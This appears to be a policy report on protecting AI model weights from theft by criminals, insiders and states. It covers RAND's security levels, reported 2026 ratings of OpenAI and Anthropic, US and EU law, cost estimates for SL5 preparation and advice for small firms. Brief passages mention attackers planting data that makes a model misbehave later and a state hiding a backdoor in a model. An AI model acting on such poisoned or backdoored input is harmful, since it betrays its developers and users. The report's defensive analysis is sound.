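A slow theft is harder to simulate than a fast one. A thief who copies ten gigabytes a day needs 200 days to take a two-terabyte file, which is longer than most companies would pay testers to stay. The testers could instead copy at that rate for four weeks and see whether anyone notices the loss of 280 gigabytes. But the result covers only the routes they used, and a state might know others.

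In a compromise assessment, investigators search logs, computers and network traffic for signs that an intruder has broken in. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has broken into its network, and the investigators would find such an intruder half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 11%. If the company instead suspected criminals, whom the investigators would find 90% of the time, the same 20% would fall to about 2%. The search is more reliable if the company keeps its logs where an intruder can't erase them, as RAND recommends for SL4. But even if the investigators are right that nobody is inside, the defences might not stop the next attempt.

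Test results also go out of date. If a developer passes every test in March and starts renting computers from a new cloud provider in April, nobody has tested the changed system.

### The ratings of December 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic had been rated at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the ratings, and its account, published by Daily Sabah, doesn't name the assessors or describe their methods. Readers therefore can't tell whether the companies lacked some items on RAND's list, failed an attack by testers, or both.

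Brianna Rosen said on the record that neither company fully meets SL3 and that a state like China calls for much stronger protection. According to Gupta, she thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the US government to provide it. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), wants the government to require more of AI companies. Both women know how states attack, but their comments are expert judgements, with no account of how anyone tested the companies.

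Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reported. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state attacks would take more investment and cooperation between industry and government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, an Anthropic spokesman said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers. Ynet added that the story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

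Anthropic's own documents make the rating plausible, because its ASL-3 standard does not cover the sophisticated insiders whom SL3 should stop. OpenAI has published too little about its security for a similar check.

The ratings are close to an estimate from a year and a half earlier. In the talk *Security* on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said that most leading developers were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and that others were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate, as no public source gave the levels.

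If both assessments are right, the two companies made little progress on RAND's scale in 18 months. But Thiergart was describing the whole group of leading developers, while the Financial Times covered only two of them. The assessors may also have been stricter than she was. A company can add many controls without reaching the next level, especially if its computing sites and staff grow at the same time.

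### What the law requires

Most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that cover the security of weights. None of them mentions a RAND level.

| Law | Who has to comply | Duty concerning weights | Required outside audit |
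|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No annual audit, but the European Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights | None |
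| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | None |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Every year |

The EU AI Act does not define "adequate." The code of practice for general-purpose models was published in July 2025 to help developers comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. That is close to RAND's OC3. A March 2025 draft had asked for at least SL3 or an equivalent goal, but the final code dropped the reference. An appendix lists measures such as a register of all the places that hold the weights and regular attack exercises. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

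California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The duty also covers models that customers can use over the internet, if the weights themselves are unreleased. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by describing modest protection and following its own description.

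The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the framework that Illinois requires must also describe how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could meet this requirement by adopting RAND's levels or another standard.

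From 2028, a new rule requires large developers to pay an independent third party to check their compliance every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the payment must not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write themselves. But the auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company whose framework aims only to stop criminals could pass every year and still be easy for a state to steal from.

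Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). An SL4 security team alone would cost about $40 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier, so these fines would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to pay for one. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. But the EU would first have to show that the company's security was inadequate, and the law sets no security level to measure it against.

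A developer may not have to report a theft of its model's weights. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* lists unauthorized access to weights among the incidents that a developer must report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. California's definition is narrower than this summary of the Illinois law, covering unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or injury. If the same condition applies in Illinois, neither state would require a report when a foreign government quietly copies a model and no one is hurt as a result.

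US federal rules for such models remain voluntary. President Trump set them up by executive order in June 2026 and left the NSA's director to decide which models they cover, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The state laws nevertheless cover nearly every major developer in the world, because they apply to any model that people in those states can use. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026.

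### What other industries' rules achieved

Other industries have decades of experience with security rules. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US compliance regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found four elements that every regime needs, and the regimes worked less well where one was weak.

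| Element | What it provides | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | The authority, staff and expertise to run the regime | The office that enforces the health-data rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches and complaints rose |
| Security requirements | A clear standard for protecting data, systems and sites | The government didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant |
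| Compliance verification | Checks that companies meet the standard | Defence contractors certified themselves, and a 2019 audit found some without multifactor authentication |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a licence or contract | Some power companies didn't fully follow the electricity grid's standards while these were voluntary, until a 2005 law allowed penalties |

The evidence is strongest on verification. When the US health department began auditing a sample of organisations that had been assessing themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Outside checks can also fail. Shops and payment companies that handle card data have to pass automated scans, but researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. An AI developer could likewise be certified at a security level it has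 not reached if the test misses its weaknesses.

Regulators can prescribe particular measures or only the result that a company must achieve. Rules for handling classified information specify the procedures in detail, while the rules for chemical plants set 18 security goals and let each plant propose how to meet them. Prescribed measures are easier to audit, but one security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies may treat them as boxes to tick. Goals leave more room for judgement, so the regulator needs people who can tell whether a plan is good enough. RAND's benchmarks similarly list measures, while its definitions of the security levels describe the result to be achieved.

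One principle behind the regimes is proportionality, which means matching requirements to an organisation's risk and ability to comply. The chemical rules applied only to plants that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Nuclear regulators estimate the costs and benefits of a new rule before imposing it. Large firms can absorb the cost of disproportionate rules, but small ones may leave the market, as some small defence contractors have done.

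The American AI laws are roughly proportionate, since they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. But revenue and the number of training operations are weak indicators of the harm a theft would do. A small firm's model with dangerous biological capabilities may never reach the threshold.

Of the four elements, Illinois will have a regulator, yearly verification and modest penalties, but no security standard specific enough to define what a developer must withstand. Mitch and colleagues outline a stronger version for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, the power to suspend operations and government standards that cover state attackers. Government hackers would also test the companies' defences. This would address the main weakness of hired testers, since an intelligence agency has some of the tools and experience of a state attacker. Developers would face higher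 costs and would have to let government hackers into their systems.

The study can't show which kind of regime leads to the fewest break-ins, because too little data on the companies' actual security is public. Its case for audits therefore rests on evidence that companies comply more when someone checks, and on the assumption that compliance reduces thefts. The researchers also spoke to few current employees of AI companies.

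### How much to publish

Published security claims help people who have to decide how far to trust a developer. A government department can use them to choose a supplier whose models are harder to steal. Other developers can see that a rival isn't skimping on security, which weakens their excuse for doing so. Some regulators already use publicity as pressure. The US health department lists every breach affecting more than 500 people on a website known as the "wall of shame".

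This pressure may work less well for model weights. Mitch and colleagues note that publicity works best where people outside the government can punish a company, for example by taking their business elsewhere. Patients whose records leak can change doctors or sue, but most people harmed with a stolen model wouldn't be the developer's customers.

Attackers can also learn from a company's claim to have reached a level. Because RAND's lists are public, a state that reads that a company is at SL3 can guess that the company lacks most SL4 measures, such as hardware limits on outgoing data. The state could probably learn as much from job advertisements, former employees and its own probing. The claim is more useful to an attacker that hasn't yet chosen a target. Suppose five companies have equally good models, and four are at SL4 and one is at SL2. An attacker that can't tell them apart and tries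 them in random order reaches the weak one on the third attempt on average, but with published ratings it can start there.

Publishing security ratings can expose the weakest company to attack before it has time to improve. A regulator could reduce this risk by collecting the ratings in confidence and naming companies only after a set deadline. A high rating may protect a company, because criminals who expect to fail have little reason to try.

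Publishing the details of a developer's security is more dangerous than publishing its security level. Knowing that one cloud provider doesn't enforce two-person approval would save an intruder months of work. A developer can publish the level it tested, the date, who carried out the test and which kinds of attacker the test excluded, and withhold the location of any unfixed weakness. If it doesn't say which attackers the test excluded, readers may take a test against criminals as proof that the weights are safe from states.

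The laws also let developers withhold some details from the public. In Illinois, a developer will have to publish only a high-level summary of each audit, according to Crowell & Moring, and the law exempts some information from public-records requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California lets a developer black out parts of its framework to protect its security, but the developer must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. An independent auditor with the full text of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could at least have confirmed whether any of the withheld caveats left the weights exposed to the attackers the company claims to stop.

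## When to start preparing for attacks by states

The laws that cover model weights don't require developers to withstand attacks by foreign states, so each company decides for itself when to prepare for them. SL4 and SL5 are expensive and most models will never need them, which is a reason to wait. But a company that starts only when it needs that protection may go without it for years.

### What takes so long

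Thiergart and colleagues organised their draft SL5 standard around this problem. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research, which OpenAI expects to do by 2028.

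The draft contains 43 controls, 14 of which concern buying, testing and tracking equipment. RAND's SL3 list has 262. The draft is shorter because it covers only the measures that a company has to plan years ahead. SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security catalogues, which later versions of the draft will map in detail.

| Slow item | What the draft asks for | Why a company can't add it quickly |
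|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Windowless, shielded rooms with double-door entrances | Builders have to include the shielding from the start |
| AI chips | Chips that hide the weights even from the computer around them | The features have to be in the design before production begins |
| Staff | Vetted custodians, working at least in pairs | Interviews and checks take time, and a private firm can see only some records |
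| Suppliers | Inspected parts, from several makers where possible | Some parts have few makers |
| Research | Detection of harmful content hidden in outside data | No reliable method exists yet |

The building rules come from the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms where people handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one unbroken barrier, and wireless devices must stay outside. Racks that hold the most sensitive systems must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

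The staffing rules are just as hard to meet at short notice. Only custodians, the highest of five employee tiers, may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. A site staffed around the clock therefore needs 336 hours of custodian time a week, or at least nine custodians working 40 hours each, not counting holiday cover. The company must screen each of them again every 13 months.

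Developers can't be sure of getting some of the technology, however much they spend. An AI system constantly takes in text, code and images from outside, and an attacker can plant material there that makes the system misbehave later. The draft tells developers to hold such data in a separate area and screen it, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

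Encryption has become less certain too. The draft protects links between sites with two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This wouldn't help if someone broke the mathematics that both devices use. In December 2026, according to Daily Sabah, the NSA said that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. A company that buys encryption equipment now may have to replace it before activating SL5.

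### A sealed device for the weights

The most important missing technology is the sealed device on RAND's SL5 list, which would use the weights to answer customers but never release them. Thiergart and colleagues want similar protection built into the AI chips themselves. Their design extends confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights internally and runs only approved code. Before the owner sends the weights, the chip proves its identity and settings with a key built in by the manufacturer. The chip itself blocks the surrounding computer from its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the data again before restoring access. If someone tampers with the chip, it can erase its contents.

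A large model runs on many chips, so the connections between them need encryption as well. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already include part of this design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, however, the chips' memory protection and code checks depend on the computer's main processor, which an intruder might control, and commercial products of this type are not guaranteed to withstand physical attacks.

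Approving each piece of code isn't enough either. An intruder could leak data by running individually harmless operations in a particular order, for example by copying a block of memory, rearranging it and sending it out as a result. The chip could check the whole sequence, as a research design called Ascend-CC does. Or the developer could merge the operations into larger programs and check each program in advance, which needs no help from the chip maker but may complicate the developer's work.

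The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof weight module eighth among the most important projects in AI security. It did not make their top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also counts how hard a project is and how much others are already doing. A single developer would therefore have trouble justifying the cost of designing one, though several developers could share it. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because customers would still see the model's answers.

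### What it is worth to start early

A company can begin the slow work without committing itself to SL5. It might spend $20 million on designing a building, on an agreement with a chip maker and on vetting its first custodians. Assume that this preparation would prevent a theft costing $300 million if the company needed SL5 before a late start could finish. If p is the chance of that happening, preparing pays when

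p × 300 > 20, or p > 6.7%

The 6.7% is based on the assumptions that the preparation finishes on time, that SL5 stops the theft, and that the money is wasted if no attack happens. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Preparing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| SL5 stops only half of such thefts | 13.3% |
| SL5 stops only one in five | 33.3% |
| There is a 30% chance that the equipment is out of date when the company needs it | 9.5% |
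| The loss is three years away, and the company could earn 10% a year on its money | 8.9% |
| All five slow items must be ready, and each has an independent 80% chance | 20.3% |
| Half of the $20 million is useful even without SL5 | 3.3% |
| The theft would also cost other people $600 million, and the company counts this | 2.2% |

Requiring all five items to be ready raises the figure so much because a shielded building is of little use without vetted staff or suitable chips. A company that prepares should therefore work on all the slow items at the same time. But if it would have to buy the same things two years later anyway, buying early costs it only the return it could have earned on the money, about $4.2 million at 10% a year. Preparing would then be worth the money at a chance as low as 1.4%.

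The chance p is easy to overestimate, since it is smaller than the chance that the company will ever need SL5. Suppose the work takes three years and the company can start now or in two years. It would be ready after three years or after five. A need that first arises after the fifth year finds it ready either way. One that arises in the first three years finds it unready either way, although starting now would still shorten the time without protection. The full benefit comes only if the need arises in the fourth or fifth year. If the chance of a first need is 5% a year, the chance that it falls in those two years is

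0.95³ − 0.95⁵ = 8.4%

which is enough to justify the $20 million. With a chance of 3% a year, the result is 5.4%, and waiting is better unless the shorter exposure makes up the difference.

Early spending makes sense mainly for work that will stay slow. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, expects AI to greatly speed up some kinds of security work before SL5 becomes necessary. He suggests that companies concentrate for now on work that AI won't accelerate much and on work that lets AI do more later. AI won't make concrete set faster, for example, but it may make checking millions of lines of code much cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly.

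Capability tests would also be more useful to a company that could put SL5 in place in six months. The ten months' warning in Anthropic's example would be enough for a company that had already done the slow preparation, but of little use to one that still needed two years or more.

### The argument for aiming at SL5

Stein-Perlman thinks developers should work towards SL5 now. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, reaches a similar conclusion from concern about China. Their reasoning combines into five premises:

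1. AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, or match human abilities generally, may arrive within a few years.
2. The theft of such a system by a rival state would make the world much more dangerous.
3. The most capable states will make the theft a top priority.
4. SL3 and SL4 will not stop an operation of that priority.
5. Reaching SL5 takes years.

If all five hold, a company that waits until it has such a system will leave it exposed during the most dangerous period.

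Stein-Perlman argues that if rivals can steal a developer's model immediately, the developer has no time for caution, because any rival that takes less care will overtake it. The size of this effect is uncertain. He estimates that AI that made a company's employees ten times faster would speed up the company's overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. A thief with far fewer chips would still start from a lower base, so his argument is stronger for a state with large data centres than for a poorer one.

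The premise about state priorities has the least evidence behind it. Arnold considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are spying on American AI developers. He cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related investigation every 12 hours, or about 730 a year across every industry. He also cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. This is good evidence that China is interested in American technology and that defences are weak, but it doesn't show that stealing model weights is among a state's few highest priorities for theft.

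RAND defines SL4 as covering only a state's ordinary operations, so it is almost by definition inadequate against a top-priority one. In 2024, RAND estimated that reaching SL5 would take around five years. Stein-Perlman doubts that money could shorten the process to less than a couple of years, but says he is only passing on impressions from conversations with security people.

Stein-Perlman and Arnold use this argument to support different policies. Stein-Perlman says that strong security isn't necessary yet and asks only that companies become able to turn it on. Arnold wants rules in proportion to the danger, with low-risk models left unregulated. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet their staff, and treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. The five premises support Stein-Perlman's proposal better than an immediate move to SL5, because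 preparing is worthwhile at a much lower probability than running a company under SL5 rules.

### Would isolation ruin the business?

Under the draft standard, the SL5 network has no connection to the outside world and no part that the public can reach, so a model kept only there can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues reply that a company close to automating its research will get more and more of its model's value from its own experiments. It could keep selling weaker models from ordinary servers. Its best model could also write research plans inside the protected area for less capable models outside to carry out, so very little data would have to cross the boundary.

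This reply holds only if the company can afford to keep its best model from customers. If a company with sales of $10 billion a year holds back its best model for six months and loses a tenth of its sales during that time, it gives up $500 million, more than the $300 million loss in the earlier example. Such a company should prepare for SL5 but switch it on only for a model whose theft would do much more harm.

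Research could suffer as well. The draft confines each group of systems that holds the weights to one site and forbids direct network links between groups. Staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted storage devices. Companies that train a model across several data centres exchange updates throughout the run, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible under their rules. They speculate about a kind of training in which the sites would exchange updates by courier once a day.

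The answer checks that Rinberg and colleagues propose would partly solve the problem for online services. They present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5. A popular service could stay open, but with much weaker protection than isolation would give.

### Can anything stop a state's top-priority operation?

States have stolen secrets that their owners had strong reasons to protect. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) gives the example of the American F-35 fighter, whose designs alone cost more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers got many of the designs by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the aircraft and using that access to reach others. If the US military could not protect the designs of its own aircraft, an AI company may have little hope of protecting its model weights from similar attacks.

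The comparison with the F-35 is imperfect because its designs had to circulate among many contractors, while the weights of a secret model can stay in one building. The draft standard also physically limits the outgoing connection, but this works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for the limit. The chips still come from outside, and a corrupt employee of the manufacturer could build in a way around every other measure.

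SL5 doesn't have to be perfect to be worth preparing for. RAND's definition requires only that it could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations. If the sceptics are right and SL5 would stop just one in five, preparing would be worthwhile in the example above only if the chance of needing it exceeded 33%. That would weaken the case for most companies, but a few would still have reason to prepare. A greater danger is that a company rejects the most burdensome measures, such as full isolation, but still calls the result SL5. It would then pay for much of the programme without being any safer from the attacker it had in mind.

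### Is SL3 enough?

A developer that wants to go no further than SL3 can cite the experts who thought it would stop every attacker. It can also argue that no state is known to have stolen model weights, and that states could use open-weight models or distillation instead.

These points are convincing for an ordinary commercial model that free rivals will match in a few months. They don't apply to a model that its developer keeps internal because it speeds up AI research. Rivals can't download or distil such a model. The lack of known thefts is also weak evidence that none have happened. Ladish says that most targets on lists leaked from the NSA never appeared in any public account of an attack.

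A more practical version of the objection is that companies should finish SL3 first. The assessments of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Designing a shielded building while neglecting stolen passwords would be a mistake, because a state will use the easiest way in. But the two projects mostly need different people. Architects and chip designers don't restrict employees' access to files, although both projects need time from the same few senior security staff.

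### Falling behind by acting alone

Operating at SL5 would slow a company's research, and a company that did this alone would lose ground to its rivals. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's whole budget, though he stresses that this figure is rough. A company with a $6 billion budget would then have $4 billion left for everything else, the same as a rival with a $4 billion budget that spent nothing on security. Ynet reported that Anthropic decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, which shows that even much smaller security improvements take time.

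Preparing for SL5 is much cheaper than operating at it, so a single company can afford to prepare, but Stein-Perlman thinks developers need to coordinate on operating at SL5. He sees one possible advantage for a company that goes first, which is that the US government might come to prefer it as a partner. This would be worth little to a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

### What SL4 buys against a determined state

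Many developers could reach SL4 without SL5's full isolation, so they will want to know how much SL4 helps against a state that has made them a top priority. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, such a state has an 80% chance per year of stealing the weights at SL3 and a 60% chance at SL4. Over two years, its chances rise to 96% and 84%. On average, the weights would stay safe about five months longer at SL4 than at SL3.

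Five months can matter for a model that open-weight rivals will soon match, but that time matters less if the state stays in the network and steals the next model too. A company that is sure it faces such an operation shouldn't assume it can safely stop at SL4.

SL4 achieves more for developers that are unsure of the threat, because it forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations. Suppose a state can run five of these a year, and eight developers have models it wants. If all eight are at SL3, it can attack each of them with an ordinary operation and have a reasonable chance of success. If all eight are at SL4, ordinary operations will probably fail, and the state could use top-priority operations against at most five of them that year, even if it gave up every other top-priority target. Ladish says SL4 may be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list.

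SL4 also changes the kind of attack a state needs. A hardware cap on outgoing data limits even the best hackers, so a state may have to send someone to carry the files out or recruit an employee who can. Police can arrest spies inside the country but can rarely arrest hackers abroad.

### What governments can supply

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the US government take on much of the cost and the work. Nevo argues that companies won't do enough by themselves because they bear only part of the damage. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. In the version on the website of its publisher, the think tank IFP, the White House would coordinate the effort over two to three years.

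| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Software | Government experts help companies search their code for flaws, and the defence research agency DARPA develops ways to rewrite insecure programs |
| Hardware | Agencies release tamper-protection technology they have kept to themselves, and fund more secure AI systems |
| Staff | Agencies design background checks that don't slow hiring too much, possibly with changes to employment law |
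| Buildings | A feasibility study, then small prototypes, then full-scale secure data centres |
| Shared services | Mock attacks every quarter by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, and intelligence on threats to AI companies |

The prototypes would run models but be too small to train large ones. They could also house a model whose developer discovers only after training that it is dangerous. This would help companies that had not prepared, since moving a model into an existing secure building is much faster than constructing a new secure building.

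The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Nevo presents the sprint as a way to keep options open without slowing AI progress, but a project of this size is an expensive way to do that. If it cost $30 billion and had a 20% chance of being needed, it would have to prevent a loss of $150 billion when needed to break even. The prototypes are easier to justify, and engineers would learn from them whether the larger project could work.

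Intelligence agencies can offer help that a company cannot buy, because they can see which companies a foreign service is targeting and can tell staff who have security clearances. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked the sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance. Such a warning is most valuable to a company that has already prepared. With a year's warning of an attack, a company that can put SL5 in place in six months has time to act, while one that needs three years can do little.

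Governments can also vet employees more thoroughly than companies can. The draft standard asks staff to fill in a private version of the US government's clearance questionnaire, which covers topics such as debts and foreign contacts. A company can check the answers only against records that private firms may lawfully use, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a top state. The completed forms would also attract spies, so a company would have to guard them almost as carefully as the weights. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million US government personnel records, including information from such questionnaires, which a foreign intelligence service can use to choose whom to blackmail.

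Counter-intelligence, or finding and stopping foreign spies, is almost by definition a government task. A company can dismiss an employee who behaves suspiciously, but it can't follow a foreign agent, intercept the agent's messages or make an arrest. Nevo wants AI staff to have clear procedures for contacting the authorities if they are threatened, and possibly special protection for the few who could undermine a whole system's security. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI first in importance. Companies can't replace such a strategy either, since they have no lawful way to retaliate against a state.

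Government help comes with conditions. Companies recruit researchers worldwide, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen those who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit the monitoring of employees. A developer that moved its best model into a government-owned data centre would also give officials a say over who can enter and perhaps over how it uses the model. Under the draft standard, by contrast, the company's own security chief certifies its protected rooms, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such a certificate means much without a government inspector.

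## How a small developer can budget for weight security

A firm with a few dozen employees can't build SL5 facilities or hire the 24 security specialists on RAND's SL3 list. It can still make theft much harder on a modest budget if it knows what its weights are worth and spends on the most likely attacks first.

### Do the weights need protecting at all?

Many small developers take an open-weight model and train it a little further on their own data. The original weights are public, so these developers only have to protect what they added. If a competitor could recreate the addition for $50,000, a 20% yearly chance of theft means an expected loss of $10,000 a year. That justifies ordinary SL1 measures and little more. The training data may need better protection than the model, because a model trained on patient records can sometimes reproduce parts of them.

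A specialist model that customers pay for and rivals can't easily reproduce justifies a substantial security budget. A theft would mainly cut the firm's sales. If a firm sells $6 million a year and a stolen copy halves its sales for three years, it loses $9 million. Lawyers and customer notices might add $1 million.

A small firm can also end up with a dangerous model, such as one that can design toxins. If it were stolen, other people would bear most of the damage, so the firm's own loss is a poor guide to the right budget. The American AI laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the firm would have to follow a standard that nobody enforces. If it can't afford to keep out criminals and insiders, it should train the model without the dangerous ability or let a better-protected organisation hold the weights. Deciding this before training costs much less than deciding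 it afterwards.

A firm that doesn't know which of these cases applies should test the model. RAND suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

### Reducing exposure before buying tools

Small models are easy to steal because their files can be copied quickly. A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes. At ten megabytes per second, a thief can copy it in 47 minutes, compared with 2.3 days for a two-terabyte model. A 200-megabyte file of additions to a public model would take 20 seconds. A small firm therefore can't count on noticing a theft in time and has to make the files hard to reach.

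The cheapest way to protect the weights is to keep fewer copies. Suppose each laptop has a 2% chance per year of being stolen or infected. If all 40 employees keep the model on their laptops, the chance that a thief reaches at least one copy is 55% a year. With five such laptops it is 10%, and if the weights are stored only on servers, there are no copies on laptops to steal.

Old copies of the weights are easy to miss when deleting files. Training software regularly saves the unfinished model so that a crash doesn't ruin the run, and the last of these saved versions may be almost as good as the final one. Engineers also make copies for experiments and forget them. A firm can search its storage for large files once a month and delete any that nobody can explain.

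Backups protect a firm from losing its model, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) includes regular backups among its 19 controls for model weights, and lists theft among the threats they reduce. One encrypted backup, with its key stored elsewhere, is probably enough for most small firms.

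Fewer people should have access too. In a firm of 40, perhaps five need to handle the files, and the rest can send requests to the model like any customer. Staff who need to work on the server can use a remote desktop, which sends only a picture of the screen to their laptop. This may also make it easier to comply with US rules. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a proposed rule for government contractors would not cover the keyboard, mouse and video signals that pass between a laptop and such a desktop.

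Customers sometimes want the model on their own machines, for example because their data must stay on site. The Mistral leak of 2024 began with copies shared in this way. If giving one customer a copy adds three percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 million loss, the firm's expected loss rises by $300,000 a year. The firm should charge that customer at least that much extra, supply an older model, or refuse.

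### Which attacks to stop first

Criminals usually start with the methods that are cheapest for them, so a firm should close those routes first and then guard against insiders.

| Order | Attack | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tricking staff into giving away passwords | Gives everyone a hardware security key and turns off weaker ways of logging in |
| 2 | Using known flaws in old software | Installs updates automatically and blocks devices that fall behind |
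| 3 | Finding a stray copy or a badly configured server | Keeps one list of all copies and checks the settings every month |
| 4 | Copying by an employee, or through an employee's account | Limits who can read the files, requires a second person's approval, and ends access on an employee's last day |
| 5 | Breaking in through a supplier | Gives suppliers no access to the weights and only short-lived keys to anything else |

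Attackers can exploit software flaws for years after they become known. RAND's examples include the SamSam criminals, who attacked companies between 2015 and 2018 using flaws that became known between 2010 and 2012. They had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix was released.

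Suppliers come last in the table because a small firm has limited influence over them, although they are a real danger. In 2022, criminals used a supplier to break into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and could reach 366 of Okta's customers.

At SL1, RAND advises firms to use established security products instead of building their own, because a homemade system is more likely to create new weaknesses than to fix old ones. This advice is useful for an AI firm whose skilled programmers may be tempted to write their own login system.

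At SL2, RAND mainly wants the firm to leave no "blind spots". Suppose an employee without a hardware key has a 10% chance per year of giving away a password. If nobody in a firm of 40 has a key, someone will almost certainly give away a password that year. If 36 people have keys and four don't, the chance is still 34%. The last four keys cost a few hundred dollars at most, but the accounts without them often belong to the founder or an outside contractor, or are old shared accounts, so someone has to insist on covering them.

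The same reasoning supports RAND's advice to finish one level before starting on the next. Decoy files from the SL3 list do little for a firm whose servers are missing last month's updates. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a small firm should adopt the cheap insider measures from SL3 once its basic measures work. RAND adds that much of the risk from insiders comes from mistakes. Second approvals and short access lists help prevent both mistakes and theft.

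### Ranking controls by the attacks they stop

A firm with many possible purchases and little money needs a way to compare them. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, developed a scoring method for this with the national cybersecurity agency, CISA. FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) works as follows:

1. Experts take a public catalogue of hacking techniques, which gives 686 combinations of a technique and the attacker's purpose in using it.
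2. For every control, they judge how well it protects against each technique, how well it detects the technique, and how well it helps the defender respond. The ratings are limited, moderate, significant or not applicable.
3. They give protection a weight of 0.4, and detection and response 0.3 each.
4. They multiply the result by a number for how serious the technique currently is, and add up the results for all techniques.

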